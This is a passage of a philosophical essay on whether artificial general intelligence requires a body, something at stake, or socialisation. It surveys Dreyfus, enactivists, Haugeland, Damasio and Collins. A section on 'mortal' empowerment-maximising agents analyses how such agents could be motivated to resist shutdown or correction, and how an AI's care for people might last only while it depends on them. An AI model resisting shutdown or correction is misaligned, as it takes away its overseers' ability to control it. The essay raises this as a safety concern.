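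This prediction now looks wrong. If you tell a current chatbot that you are making an omelette, that it is raining and that your guest is allergic to milk, it will leave out the butter and ignore the rain. If you add that the herbs are in the garden, it will take the rain into account. The chatbot does this without a body or rules written for the purpose. In 2021 Wolfendale could still object that a network learned what was relevant to one task, and that engineers had to retrain it from scratch before it could consider anything else. LLMs have largely removed this limit because they can use new information as soon as it appears in the prompt. But they are still more brittle than people, as *NeuroAI and Beyond* notes.

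A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the chatbot's sense of relevance is second-hand, because people with bodies wrote the text it learned from and mentioned what mattered to them. That is very likely true, but it helps the other side at least as much. In Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, Andreas Matthias reports asking Microsoft's Copilot what it would feel like to paint his bedroom walls bright red. It replied that the room might feel cozy but also too stimulating for sleep, and suggested red pillows instead. Matthias concludes that bodily experience, once people have put it into words, is enough to give a model a working understanding of bodies. One plausible answer is weak evidence, especially since people have written a great deal about bedroom colours. But if he is even partly right, a generally intelligent system may need to learn from people with bodies without needing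 a body itself. The sociologist Harry Collins had pressed a related point against Dreyfus long before LLMs. Dreyfus's argument remains strongest for things that people rarely put into words, such as how much pressure a particular eggshell will take.

### Abstract thought and bodily experience

Lakoff and Johnson addressed abstract thought, where the software view is easiest to defend. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and later books, they argued that people think in metaphors as well as talk in them, and that the basic metaphors come from the body.

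One of their examples is the link between quantity and height. We say that prices rise and temperatures fall, and we call a large number high. A child who pours water into a glass sees the level go up, and one who adds blocks to a pile sees it get taller. Quantity and height increase together so often that the child comes to think of quantity in terms of height, and later does the same with things that have no height, such as unemployment. The metaphor also lets people reason about quantity as they would about height, for example by asking whether climbing prices will level off or come down.

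A more ambitious example concerns logic. Anyone who has put a cup in a box and the box in a cupboard knows that the cup is in the cupboard. Lakoff and Johnson think people use this knowledge to reason about categories, which they treat as containers. Whales are in the class of mammals, and mammals are in the class of animals, so whales are in the class of animals. If they are right, even the syllogism, the standard example of pure reason, comes from experience with physical containers.

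Even if people learn logic this way, it doesn't follow that every mind must. The inference about the cup works because if one thing is in a second and the second is in a third, then the first is in the third. "Earlier than" and "greater than" have the same pattern, and a program can follow it without ever having handled a cup. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the general point that a system might reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human internal representations.

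Wolfendale thinks much of the literature on embodiment mistakes facts about human minds for facts about any possible mind. People locate a noise partly by a shortcut that depends on the distance between their ears, but that doesn't mean hearing requires a head of a certain width. He also distinguishes what enables an ability from what limits it. For example, fingers may enable a child to count without limiting arithmetic to numbers up to ten.

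Wolfendale's best example is Smale's theorem, which implies that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing, provided its surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and when Stephen Smale proved the theorem, nobody could picture how to do it. Several mathematicians worked together to find a way, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. They had different bodily resources but were thinking about the same object. Wolfendale saw no good reason why humans, aliens and AIs could not collaborate in the same way, and the work of Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis looks very much like an example of such collaboration. Morin had hands and had moved through space all his life, so like Helen Keller he is not an example of a mind without senses.

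One can accept that the body deeply influences human thought and still conclude that intelligence doesn't need one. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* takes the computational view of intelligence but holds that a mind's physical material largely determines what it is good and bad at. Human brains developed to regulate a body, perceive and move, which is why a pocket calculator beats us at arithmetic. On this account, the body explains the particular strengths and weaknesses of human intelligence, and a machine with a different origin would have different ones.

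Lakoff and Johnson's followers could answer that such a machine would not share our concepts, so "prices rose" would mean something different to it. That may be true, and it could make the machine poor at interpreting people, which matters if AGI has to match the breadth of human intelligence. But the machine would still have concepts, even if they differed from ours, and it would fall short in only one area.

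### Life and a point of view

Enactivists aim to show that the body does more than help cognition. Evan Thompson, one of the best-known enactivists, explains in a book review (*Evolving Enactivism*, 2018) that for proponents of embodied cognitive science, the body beyond the brain plays a causal role in cognition and is also a proper part of it.

The argument usually starts with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is good only because the bacterium needs material and energy to keep rebuilding itself, and will fall apart without them. Because the bacterium can fail in this way, some things around it are worth approaching and others are worth avoiding. Enactivists regard this as the simplest form of a point of view, and see human minds as a far more elaborate version.

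Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, turns this into an argument against AGI. Of the seven abilities that he says make up general intelligence, he grants that programs can reason, solve problems and learn, at least where someone can state the task formally. He denies that they can use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know. Setting goals is the most important of these, and in his view it requires autopoiesis, which means that a system produces its own parts. A cell's metabolism makes the proteins and fats that form its enzymes and membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions inside the cell that the metabolism needs to continue. Nobody assigned the cell its first goal, which is to stay alive, whereas a program's goals always come from its programmers, however indirectly.

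Jaeger doesn't think a robot body would help. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one computer can run any program, and a robot's software reaches the world only through sensors and motors that someone else designed. A cell has no such division, because the enzymes that read its genes are themselves made by reading those genes. He accepts that a program could simulate a self-producing system, but argues that the simulation would be incomplete and still wouldn't be building itself out of any material. If AGI ever arrives, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

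Jaeger also offers his own solution to the problem of relevance. To solve a problem by search, a system must first know which possibilities to search. Picking out the relevant ones requires another search, which raises the same problem, and so on without end. He thinks organisms avoid this regress because survival determines what is relevant to them, whereas a program operates in a "small world" where someone has already defined every problem.

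Some of this no longer seems right. Jaeger wrote that there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct, yet LLMs explain puns and ask users which of two meanings they intended. He could call this mimicry, but he listed ambiguity among the things general intelligence can handle, and if no amount of successful handling counts, it is unclear what ability the machine lacks. The Riemann proof is less of a problem for him than one might expect, because he had already included long mathematical proofs among the well-defined tasks at which programs beat people. The statement to be proved was well defined, though the task of finding the ideas for the proof may not have been.

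The larger difficulty is that very little of what people find relevant in a day has to do with staying alive. The need to survive explains why sugar matters to a bacterium, but not why a mathematician tries one lemma rather than another or why a cook puts a guest's allergy ahead of the recipe. Even if life supplies the first distinction between good and bad, the others must come from something else, such as learning or language, and Jaeger has not shown that a machine couldn't acquire those without that first distinction. He could reply that nothing would matter to such a machine, but that is a claim about caring, and he would have to argue separately that intelligence depends on caring.

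Thompson also wrote a much blunter letter to Nature with José Muñoz, Javier Bernácer and the philosopher Alva Noë, titled *Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence*. According to Daily Philosophy, they argue that LLMs cannot replicate the biological foundation of human intelligence and will never achieve true AGI, because they lack physical embodiment. "Never" is justified only if the constitutive claim is true, because if LLMs merely lacked bodies, engineers could give them some. The conclusion holds for all AI only if the body has to be a living one and nothing we build could be alive. Jaeger, for one, leaves open the possibility of building something alive in a biological laboratory.

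Noë and Thompson give more of their reasons in *LLMs don't know anything*, a letter written with the psychologist and philosopher Mariel Goddu. The three compare an LLM to a map, which does not know the way home. They argue that people use both for their own purposes, and that the knowledge belongs to the users. They also describe someone watching a light on a wall turn green, yellow, red, then green again. The observer can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. They hold that people acquire the idea of a cause by acting and seeing what their actions do, and that no amount of prediction can replace this.

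The traffic light example is a good argument against learning by prediction alone, but it is less clear that it applies to AI agents. An agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and finds that the error has gone has made a change and observed its effect. Goddu and her co-authors would deny that the agent did anything, since they don't consider LLMs agents. That denial relies on their comparison of LLMs with a map, which is a poor one because a map does not find a new route when a bridge is closed. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to critics who call LLMs "just" something simple without saying which critical capacity is missing. Goddu and her co-authors do name one, causal understanding, so their claim can be tested, unlike the comparison with a map.

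In *Rage against the machine*, Noë argues that resistance is central to thinking. People learning the piano struggle to move their hands in the unnatural ways it requires, and pianists make music partly by pushing back against the instrument. Speakers likewise argue about words while using them, and so change the language. Computers, he writes, "don't have concerns of their own, and they make no new games." This describes well how people learn, but as an argument about machines it assumes that only creatures with concerns of their own can make new games. Noë doesn't defend that assumption against the possibility that a machine without concerns could invent a good game.

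Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Cincinnati, makes a narrower claim. Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, argued that a science of cognition must study people as embodied, social animals, and that LLMs cannot replace all other theories of how people think. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he said that LLMs are not intelligent in the way humans are, because they are not really in the world and don't care about their survival. Someone who believes in AGI as software could accept nearly all of this, because LLMs could still be intelligent in some other way. Chemero (2026), in *Intertwined Creatures*, treats social interaction as central, along with the body, and rejects the idea that minds are private and sealed off from each other. If minds are shared to that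 extent, a body alone would not be enough for intelligence either.

### What a single kind of example can show

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop in August 2025, hypothesizes that general intelligence requires a body, without relying on these philosophical arguments. Its main evidence is that all agreed examples of intelligence have bodies. It also points to a continuous evolutionary line from the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to the more advanced behaviour of humans.

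Those examples all have bodies, but they also all have cells and contain water, so the sample can't show which shared feature intelligence needs. The continuity between humans and other animals doesn't single out the body either, because octopuses have highly capable bodies but haven't developed science. Pothos and Widdows tie human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which language, especially writing, made possible. If they are right, text might give a machine what separates us from octopuses.

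The same kind of inference recently failed for fluent conversation. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, points out that throughout human evolution only embodied, self-maintaining agents produced fluent communication. In 2015 one could have said of fluent conversation what *NeuroAI and Beyond* says of intelligence, that every agreed example came from something with a body. Then LLMs learned to converse. The case shows that a record without exceptions is weak evidence when nobody has yet tried the alternative. Macrine draws a different lesson, that people keep treating fluency as a sign of an agent even when they know none is there. Her warning applies to anyone who infers a mind from good conversation alone.

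*NeuroAI and Beyond* defines embodiment broadly, which makes its hypothesis easier to satisfy. An embodied system can be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it senses and acts on its surroundings, has a body that those surroundings constrain, and keeps an identity over time. Jaeger would reject a simulated body because it does not make itself. Ma and Narayanan would accept one, so *NeuroAI and Beyond* is closer to them than to the enactivists on what to build next.

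## The view that intelligence needs something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland, who had studied with Dreyfus, tried to show in his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language* that intelligence depends on caring about something, which Jaeger did not show. Critics of AI still quote Haugeland's line that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought that a system that doesn't care how things turn out lacks the ability to follow an ordinary story or conversation.

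### Why a reader might have to care

In the 1970s, AI researchers tried to build programs that could work out a text's meaning from its words using a grammar, a dictionary and a store of facts. Haugeland replied that a reader always has to draw on something larger than the sentence itself. He described four ways this happens, which he called holisms. In *Haugeland’s understanding*, Lemelin (2025) examines all four in relation to LLMs.

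A reader has to fit each remark into a consistent pattern, much as a spectator can call one push of a bottle cap a queen move only if the other pushes also make sense as chess. A reader also needs common sense, for instance to see that "it" means the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". And a reader needs a sense of the whole situation, which is why a detective novelist can hide important clues among unimportant ones. Lemelin thinks that LLMs can now do all of this. ChatGPT correctly said that the raincoat was wet and explained that a wet bathtub would be an odd reason for leaving a coat there. Researchers, even Gary Marcus, conceded that LLMs had beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a standard test made up of such ambiguous sentences.

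That leaves existential holism, Haugeland's name for what the reader's own life contributes. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, retells one of his examples. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, the rat fled up her trousers, where she risked squashing it if she took a step. She had to take her jeans down in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out, and the passers-by clapped. A translator into German would have to choose among several words for "sheepish", which suggest simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness. Haugeland argued that the translator could choose correctly only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing, and that embarrassment makes sense only to a being whose self matters to it and can be compromised.

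In another example, from Aesop, a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off its tail, and the snake takes revenge on his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes that they be friends, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son and the snake can never forget its tail. A reader who had never had anything to lose might agree with the farmer that they are even and find the snake unreasonable.

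Haugeland's claim has failed as a prediction about what machines would be able to do. LLMs routinely translate anecdotes like the one about the rat, and they can explain why the snake says no. According to Lancaster University, Haugeland's own test was whether a text enables a machine to answer the questions that it would enable competent people to answer. LLMs now pass that test for short stories like these.

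Haugeland was probably wrong to assume that only someone who can feel embarrassment can know how it works. A parent who has never had stage fright can recognise it in a child because they have watched and listened to other people. Haugeland could answer that the parent has at least been afraid of something. That is true, and no human example can avoid this objection, since everyone has cared about something. LLMs may be the first readers available for testing that don't care about anything.

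Lemelin defends Haugeland in a different way. He grants that the output of LLMs is often indistinguishable from a person's, but denies that they understand it. He calls most views about machine understanding "additive". On these views, a human reader is a text processor with a sense of self added, so an LLM already has most of what a human reader has. Lemelin prefers a "transformative" view, on which caring changes all of a reader's more basic abilities. Human reading and machine reading are then different abilities that happen to produce similar text. The usual reply is that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though they do it very differently. Lemelin answers that people and LLMs were never equivalent in understanding.

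He illustrates the difference with a biologist who studies cell division. Getting the details right matters to her because it affects her goals, her self-respect and her life with other people. Caring about biology in the fullest sense means being ready to give up her whole framework if it fails, even though she might then no longer know who she was professionally. Haugeland's model for this was the scientist in the middle of a scientific revolution. Such a person could lose a way of making sense of things, and Lemelin says explicitly that this "death" is not biological.

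This describes some good scientists very well. A biologist who cares about the truth will look for her own mistakes when nobody is checking. But having a lot at stake can also make people worse at this, as when a researcher who has built a career on a theory is the last to abandon it. Caring matters less where an outside check exists. The proof-checkers passed the Riemann proof because each step followed from earlier ones, and they would have rejected a bad proof however much Alpöge cared about it. If caring contributes something to intelligence that a machine can't get otherwise, we should look for it in work that has no such check, and Lemelin doesn't identify a task of that kind that LLMs must fail. Without one, his claim is that caring is part of what intelligence is, and no performance could count for or against it. Haugeland was more cautious about machines, writing that they lack a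 personality "at present".

Terry Winograd, the computer scientist after whom the challenge was named, wrote an early program that discussed and rearranged coloured blocks, and later became a critic of AI. In *Machines of Caring Grace* (2024), he says that Haugeland's line is as true of LLMs as it was of older systems. He compares AI to a bureaucracy, where a clerk says that he understands your concern but the rules are the rules. The people who design a bureaucracy leave out care on purpose, to keep personal judgement out of decisions.

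Winograd doesn't hold that intelligence needs care, although people sometimes cite him for that view. He writes that "care is not a form of intelligence" and calls it a foundation of human meaning. The slides for a later talk, *What's up with AI* (2025), list ten candidates for the difference between humans and computers, including consciousness, intelligence and understanding, and set the word "Care" apart from them. On this view a machine could be highly intelligent and still not care. Bureaucracy illustrates the difference. People usually complain that it treats them badly. It can also be stupid, as when a clerk applies a rule to a case the rule's author never imagined, but a cleverer clerk could fix that without being any kinder.

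### Damasio and the Iowa gambling task

Haugeland's evidence was a handful of stories, but the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio drew on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down at the front of the brain. They coped badly with social life, yet *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* recounts that they did adequately on the usual cognitive tests. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposed that the body reacts when a choice turns out well or badly, for example with a faster heartbeat, and that part of this reaction returns when a similar choice comes up later, steering the person towards or away from it. He thought these signals were most useful when nobody could calculate the outcome in advance.

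Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to test the idea. A player draws cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing what is in them. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | –$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | –$250 |
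| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that in the original studies, healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients preferred A and B to the end. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The patients reacted after wins and losses. But according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, they did not develop an anticipatory reaction that would have distinguished good decks from bad before they drew.

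Later researchers have questioned almost every step from these results to the hypothesis. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists the main objections. Players may simply work out which decks pay, without needing a hunch. It is unclear whether the bodily reactions come before the choices or follow from them, and healthy players differ a great deal in their strategies. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* raises the most awkward problem, a growing number of studies in which healthy players keep choosing deck B. In one of them, which Bechara worked on, they preferred it to the other three decks. Nine of deck B's ten cards are pure gain, so people may respond more to how often they lose than to how much. That would also explain the appeal of deck C, where a loss only cancels the gain on the same card, so the player never ends a turn worse off.

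Damasio's defenders reply that these criticisms don't refute his theory and that other kinds of data support it. They add that he claimed emotion comes first and helps explicit knowledge to form, not that bodily signals replace reasoning. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the gambling task much less decisive than its fame suggests.

Even if Damasio is right about people, the task is weak evidence about machines. A program that kept a running average for each deck would settle on C and D after a few dozen cards, with nothing to lose. The task also doesn't compare people who have stakes with people who don't, since the patients had as much to lose as anyone, in the game and in their lives. On Damasio's account, they lacked a signal that made earlier losses influence the next choice. The same account suggests that a person can keep the abilities that cognitive tests measure and still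 be unable to manage their own life. Anyone who thinks an AGI should be able to manage its own affairs for years has some reason to take that seriously.

### Agents that can come to an end

Damasio also co-wrote a much more general proposal, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). The paper attempts to describe what it takes for an agent to have something at stake, using the language of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error.

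Christov-Moore and colleagues describe an agent as having sensors, a policy that chooses what to do, and actuators that do it. In most simulations, events in the simulated world can't damage these parts. A chess program that is losing can still see the whole board and move any piece the rules allow. The researchers want the agent to be part of its environment, so that events can change its sensors, policy and actuators. For example, its eyesight might fade unless it finds some resource, or it might lose a limb.

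A terminal state is one that an agent can't leave. In ordinary simulations, reaching one usually ends the round, and the program resets. Christov-Moore and colleagues mean terminal states with no reset, and they call an agent that faces them mortal. An agent has integrity as long as it can keep out of terminal states. Its health is the probability that it will keep its integrity over some period, and its vulnerability is how much changes to its own parts raise the probability of a terminal state. An agent can lose its integrity before it reaches a terminal state. Suppose a rover has driven into a crater too steep to climb out of, where no sunlight reaches its solar panels. All its parts work and it has a day of battery left, but it has already lost its integrity because it can't avoid running out of power for good.

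How should such an agent act, if it can't foresee every danger? Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that it should keep its options open, and they measure options by empowerment, a quantity that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. (Polani is another of the ten.) Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow:

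*E* = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′), where *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) – *H*(*S*′ | *A*)

*A* is the action and *S*′ is the later state. *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, before we know which action the agent took, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference is how much we learn about the later state from knowing the action. The maximum is over every probability distribution over the available actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

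If each action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight different states has log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If an injury leaves it able to reach only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0. Empowerment depends on control as well as variety. If the robot's steering fails and it ends up in one of the eight states purely by chance, both terms of the difference are 3 bits and its empowerment is zero.

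An agent's empowerment also depends on how far ahead one looks. The rover in the crater can still turn its wheels and camera in many ways, so it has plenty of empowerment over the next minute but almost none over the next week. Christov-Moore and colleagues focus on the long run, where they connect survival with intelligence. They argue that an agent that has to keep its options open for a long time in a changing world can't rely on habits suited to one task. It has to learn what causes what, including how its own body works and what other agents will do. When it predicts a loss of integrity, it receives a negative signal, which they take to be the basis of emotion. If the agent can't resolve the problem, the signal becomes stress and prompts it to revise its policy or its model of the world.

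That gives caring a specific role in thinking, which Haugeland never quite did. Caring tells the agent which of its many errors are urgent. But this doesn't show that only caring could play that role. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that today's AI generalises poorly in open-ended settings and has been limited to fairly short tasks. The Riemann proof doesn't fit the second claim very well, though mathematics is about as stable an environment as there is.

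Empowerment is also an odd measure of what matters to people. A choice among eight television channels counts as 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight careers. People who care about something often give up options for it, as parents do. In a passage quoted in Winograd's slides, Scot Rousse and David Spivak describe raising a child and sustaining a loving relationship as projects with no definite optimal solution, which people live with in uncertainty and commitment. Rousse also co-wrote the empowerment proposal, which is hard to reconcile with that description. In the proposal's defense, children and friends sometimes widen a person's options in the long run, but that is rarely why people stay with them.

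The proposal, like Haugeland, borrows vocabulary from Heidegger. It uses "being-towards-death" to mean the drift of an unmaintained system towards a terminal state, whereas Haugeland uses it to mean the possible collapse of a way of life. For Christov-Moore and colleagues, a robot that kept its batteries charged would have something at stake, but for Lemelin it would still not give a damn.

### Experiments on agents with needs

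Kingson Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven built small systems along these lines in *Need is All You Need* (2024), training neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The image a network received and the way it classified that image could change its learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts after each example. A mistake could therefore damage its ability to learn. During training, the researchers changed which labels went with which images, so the networks had to replace old associations with new ones. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was largest when the labels changed fastest.

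The result is interesting because one might expect vulnerability to be only a handicap. But the benefit may come from a learning rate that varies with circumstances, and engineers can vary a learning rate without making the network depend on it for anything. The task is also very far from general intelligence, and LLMs became much more general than these networks without any comparable vulnerability.

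Christov-Moore and colleagues describe two more results of this kind. Naoto Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi built agents that switched between behaviours according to the state of their bodies. These agents did better than standard designs, and by a wider margin in more complex environments. Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and his colleagues gave agents no reward, only a drive to keep the variety of their future actions and states as large as possible. Death would end that variety, so the agents avoided it without being told to. They went straight to food when their energy was low and wandered otherwise.

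The second experiment shows that something like self-preservation can arise from a more general drive. Neither experiment rules out that agents without needs could have learned the same behaviour from a suitable reward.

### Survival as one goal among many

Ma and Narayanan make roughly this objection in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They discuss Damasio and accept that staying alive takes intelligence, because the physical world is rich in information and constantly changing, which makes survival a hard and very long task. They argue that a complex enough goal, or several goals together, in a complex enough digital environment would demand as much intelligence, and the agent would not have to be alive. They broadly agree with David Silver and his colleagues, who argued in 2021 that maximising a rich enough reward is all that intelligent behaviour requires, but they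 add that the reward must be grounded in something of real use.

A defender of stakes can argue that survival is different from other goals because they all depend on it. An agent that fails at chess can play again, while one that fails to survive can't pursue anything. That is correct, but an agent's other goals can also be its reason to survive. An agent that wants to finish a ten-year project has a reason to keep itself running for ten years, even if it places no value on existing. A good part of human caution may be like this, for example when someone with young children gives up motorcycling.

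Ma and Narayanan's example of an agent that earns money online is less neutral than it looks, because they assume in a footnote that computing power and energy are so abundant that running it costs nothing. If the agent had to pay for its server out of its earnings, and the operator would delete it if it couldn't, it would have to weigh a risky product against next month's bill. It would probably behave more carefully, but it is doubtful that it would be more intelligent. A person with rent to pay may plan better than one with an inheritance, or may be too worried to plan at all, but we wouldn't judge either person's intelligence by whether they had to pay rent.

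A penalty or reward might change what an agent does without mattering to the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow that even an ordinary reinforcement learner has a slight degree of embodiment, because rewards change its policy. They suggest going further in a simulation by, for example, blurring the agent's camera as its energy store runs down, or erasing parts of its memory. But the energy store, like the reward, is a number in a program. Anyone who thinks a reward can't matter to a system because it is only a number should say the same about the energy, as enactivists would.

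The best reply is that a score in a game affects what a program learns, while the energy store determines whether the agent can see, move or continue at all. If having stakes means that an agent's ability to function depends on how things go, then stakes come in degrees, a simulated agent can have them, and they don't require feelings. By this measure the engineering consultant has almost none, because a bad bridge design doesn't make it any worse at reading the next drawing. Its mistakes did change it during training, so it had slightly more at stake then than it does at work.

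That reply makes stakes something that engineers can build, which weakens any argument that software can never have them. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger’s Bots* (2023) agrees with Haugeland that current systems are indifferent, but suggests that developers could breed responsible ones by selection, as farmers bred better livestock. However, developers would be selecting for behavior they can see, so they would get models that seem to care more, whether or not the models do care. The essay acknowledges that a driverless car that brakes for an obstacle may only appear responsible, and calls the illusion useful.

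### From looking after oneself to looking after others

Deliberately giving an AI system a drive to survive is alarming, and Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. They offer no experiments to support either claim.

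Their formalism makes the worry worse. If nobody switches the agent on again, shutdown is a terminal state with zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a direct motive to prevent it. They hope that such agents will be wary of irreversible actions in general, and call this a possible guardrail. But they also define terminal states relative to the agent, so it learns to avoid losing its own options, and people who can switch off a capable agent threaten those options. This doesn't count against the claim that intelligence needs stakes, but if the claim were true, it would be a reason to be more careful about building AGI.

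The safety case therefore depends on agents that care for themselves also coming to care for others. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents in a shared world can usually reach more futures together than alone, so each has a reason to keep the others healthy. They add that an agent has no fixed boundary and learns to treat whatever it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself, which can come to include its partners.

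Yoshida and Man tested something close to this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They simulated pairs of agents in simple environments where each agent had to keep its internal state within limits to survive. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the experimenters also added the partner's distress to the agent's own in the quantity that the agent was trying to keep low. Agents helped their partners only in the second condition.

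Christov-Moore and colleagues count this result as support, since care appeared when the boundary of the self widened. But it seems at least as much a warning that vulnerability isn't enough to produce care. Both kinds of agent were vulnerable, and those that only knew of their partner's need didn't help at all. The experimenters had to supply the concern for the partner. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also had to supply it in their test, in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more. The agent did so when the pet's states were among those whose variety it was trying to increase.

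Without coupling of that kind, an agent helps others only as long as it benefits from helping. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their argument to "sufficiently interdependent" settings. Two climbers on one rope will look after each other even if they are not friends, but the rope doesn't make them care what happens to each other after the climb. An AI system that needs people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to look after them, but would lose that reason once machines could do the work.

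## The view that intelligence comes from belonging to a society

The agents in Yoshida and Man's experiment had partners, but no language or customs to learn from them. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks this kind of learning matters more than having a body. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes human intelligence as the property of societies, not of individuals. People acquire it by growing up and working among others, a process he calls socialisation. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not stated, or cannot state, explicitly. For example, most adults have a fair idea of when a joke is acceptable at a funeral, but few could write down the rules.

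### Whose body a language depends on

Collins developed this view during an argument with Dreyfus that lasted from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. Dreyfus held that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) agreed that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but denied that each member needs such a body to learn the language.

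Dreyfus's favourite example was the chair. He argued that we have the concept because human knees bend in a way that makes sitting comfortable. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, and Dreyfus thought this was because of the lion's body. Collins thought it was because of the lion's companions. Most of them have lions' bodies and interests, so they would not talk about chairs as people do. He thought that a cub that could talk and grew up in a human family would learn to speak about chairs as we do.

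The cub would have what Collins calls interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with its practitioners, without being able to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) contrast this with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They think societies could hardly function without interactional expertise. The manager of a large scientific project can't do most of the jobs she supervises, and a grant reviewer may never have done an experiment like the one proposed, yet both have to make sound technical judgements.

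Collins and Evans's boldest claim is that a person who has only talked about a practice could, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. On this view, someone who had been blind and in a wheelchair for years could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, despite being unable to return a serve. Collins and Evans didn't entirely believe this, and tried to find where it failed by asking blind and sighted people to pass as each other under questioning. According to Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. The groups were small, but Collins had predicted that blind people would do better, since they spend their lives listening to sighted people, who rarely spend much time listening to them.

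### Madeleine

The most famous case in the debate is Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, but she spoke fluently and had learned a great deal from books people read to her. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who was trying to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules, cited her against Dreyfus. He reasoned that if Madeleine had acquired common sense with so little use of her body, a computer could acquire it without one.

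In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had physical and emotional feelings, a body with an inside and an outside, and long practice at dealing with people. When someone read to her, she could imagine herself in the situation, and Dreyfus thought this might be necessary for getting common sense even from books. He used Lenat's own example, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader who can imagine wanting the dog can tell that "it" means the dog without consulting a list of facts about dogs and windows.

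LLMs can handle such sentences, and the omelette example, without hand-written rules or a body. This supports Dreyfus's doubts about Lenat's method, but his explanation of how people understand the Mary example doesn't show what a machine would need to understand it.

Collins agreed with Lenat about the body, but he thought that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them. He thought Madeleine had become fluent because people talked with her. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger questioned how much of a body Madeleine really lacked, and challenged Collins to show how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but added that the body Selinger required was still "a vestigial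 thing". Dreyfus granted that both had a point, but maintained that full understanding needs bodily engagement. According to Collins, this committed Dreyfus to saying that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

Thirteen years later, Collins conceded more. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) called his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty". He now had a worry that he illustrated with imaginary aliens, though cats and dogs illustrate it just as well. Many of them grow up surrounded by human conversation, but none has ever learned to talk. A learner therefore needs the right kind of brain as well as the company of speakers. Madeleine had such a brain because she belonged to a species whose brains had evolved along with hands, speech and an upright walk. Collins called this the species body, to distinguish it from the individual body that Madeleine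 could barely use. He also discussed a generalised body, which has a sense of movement, of up and down and of the pull of gravity. Madeleine had that too, but a computer without robotic parts does not.

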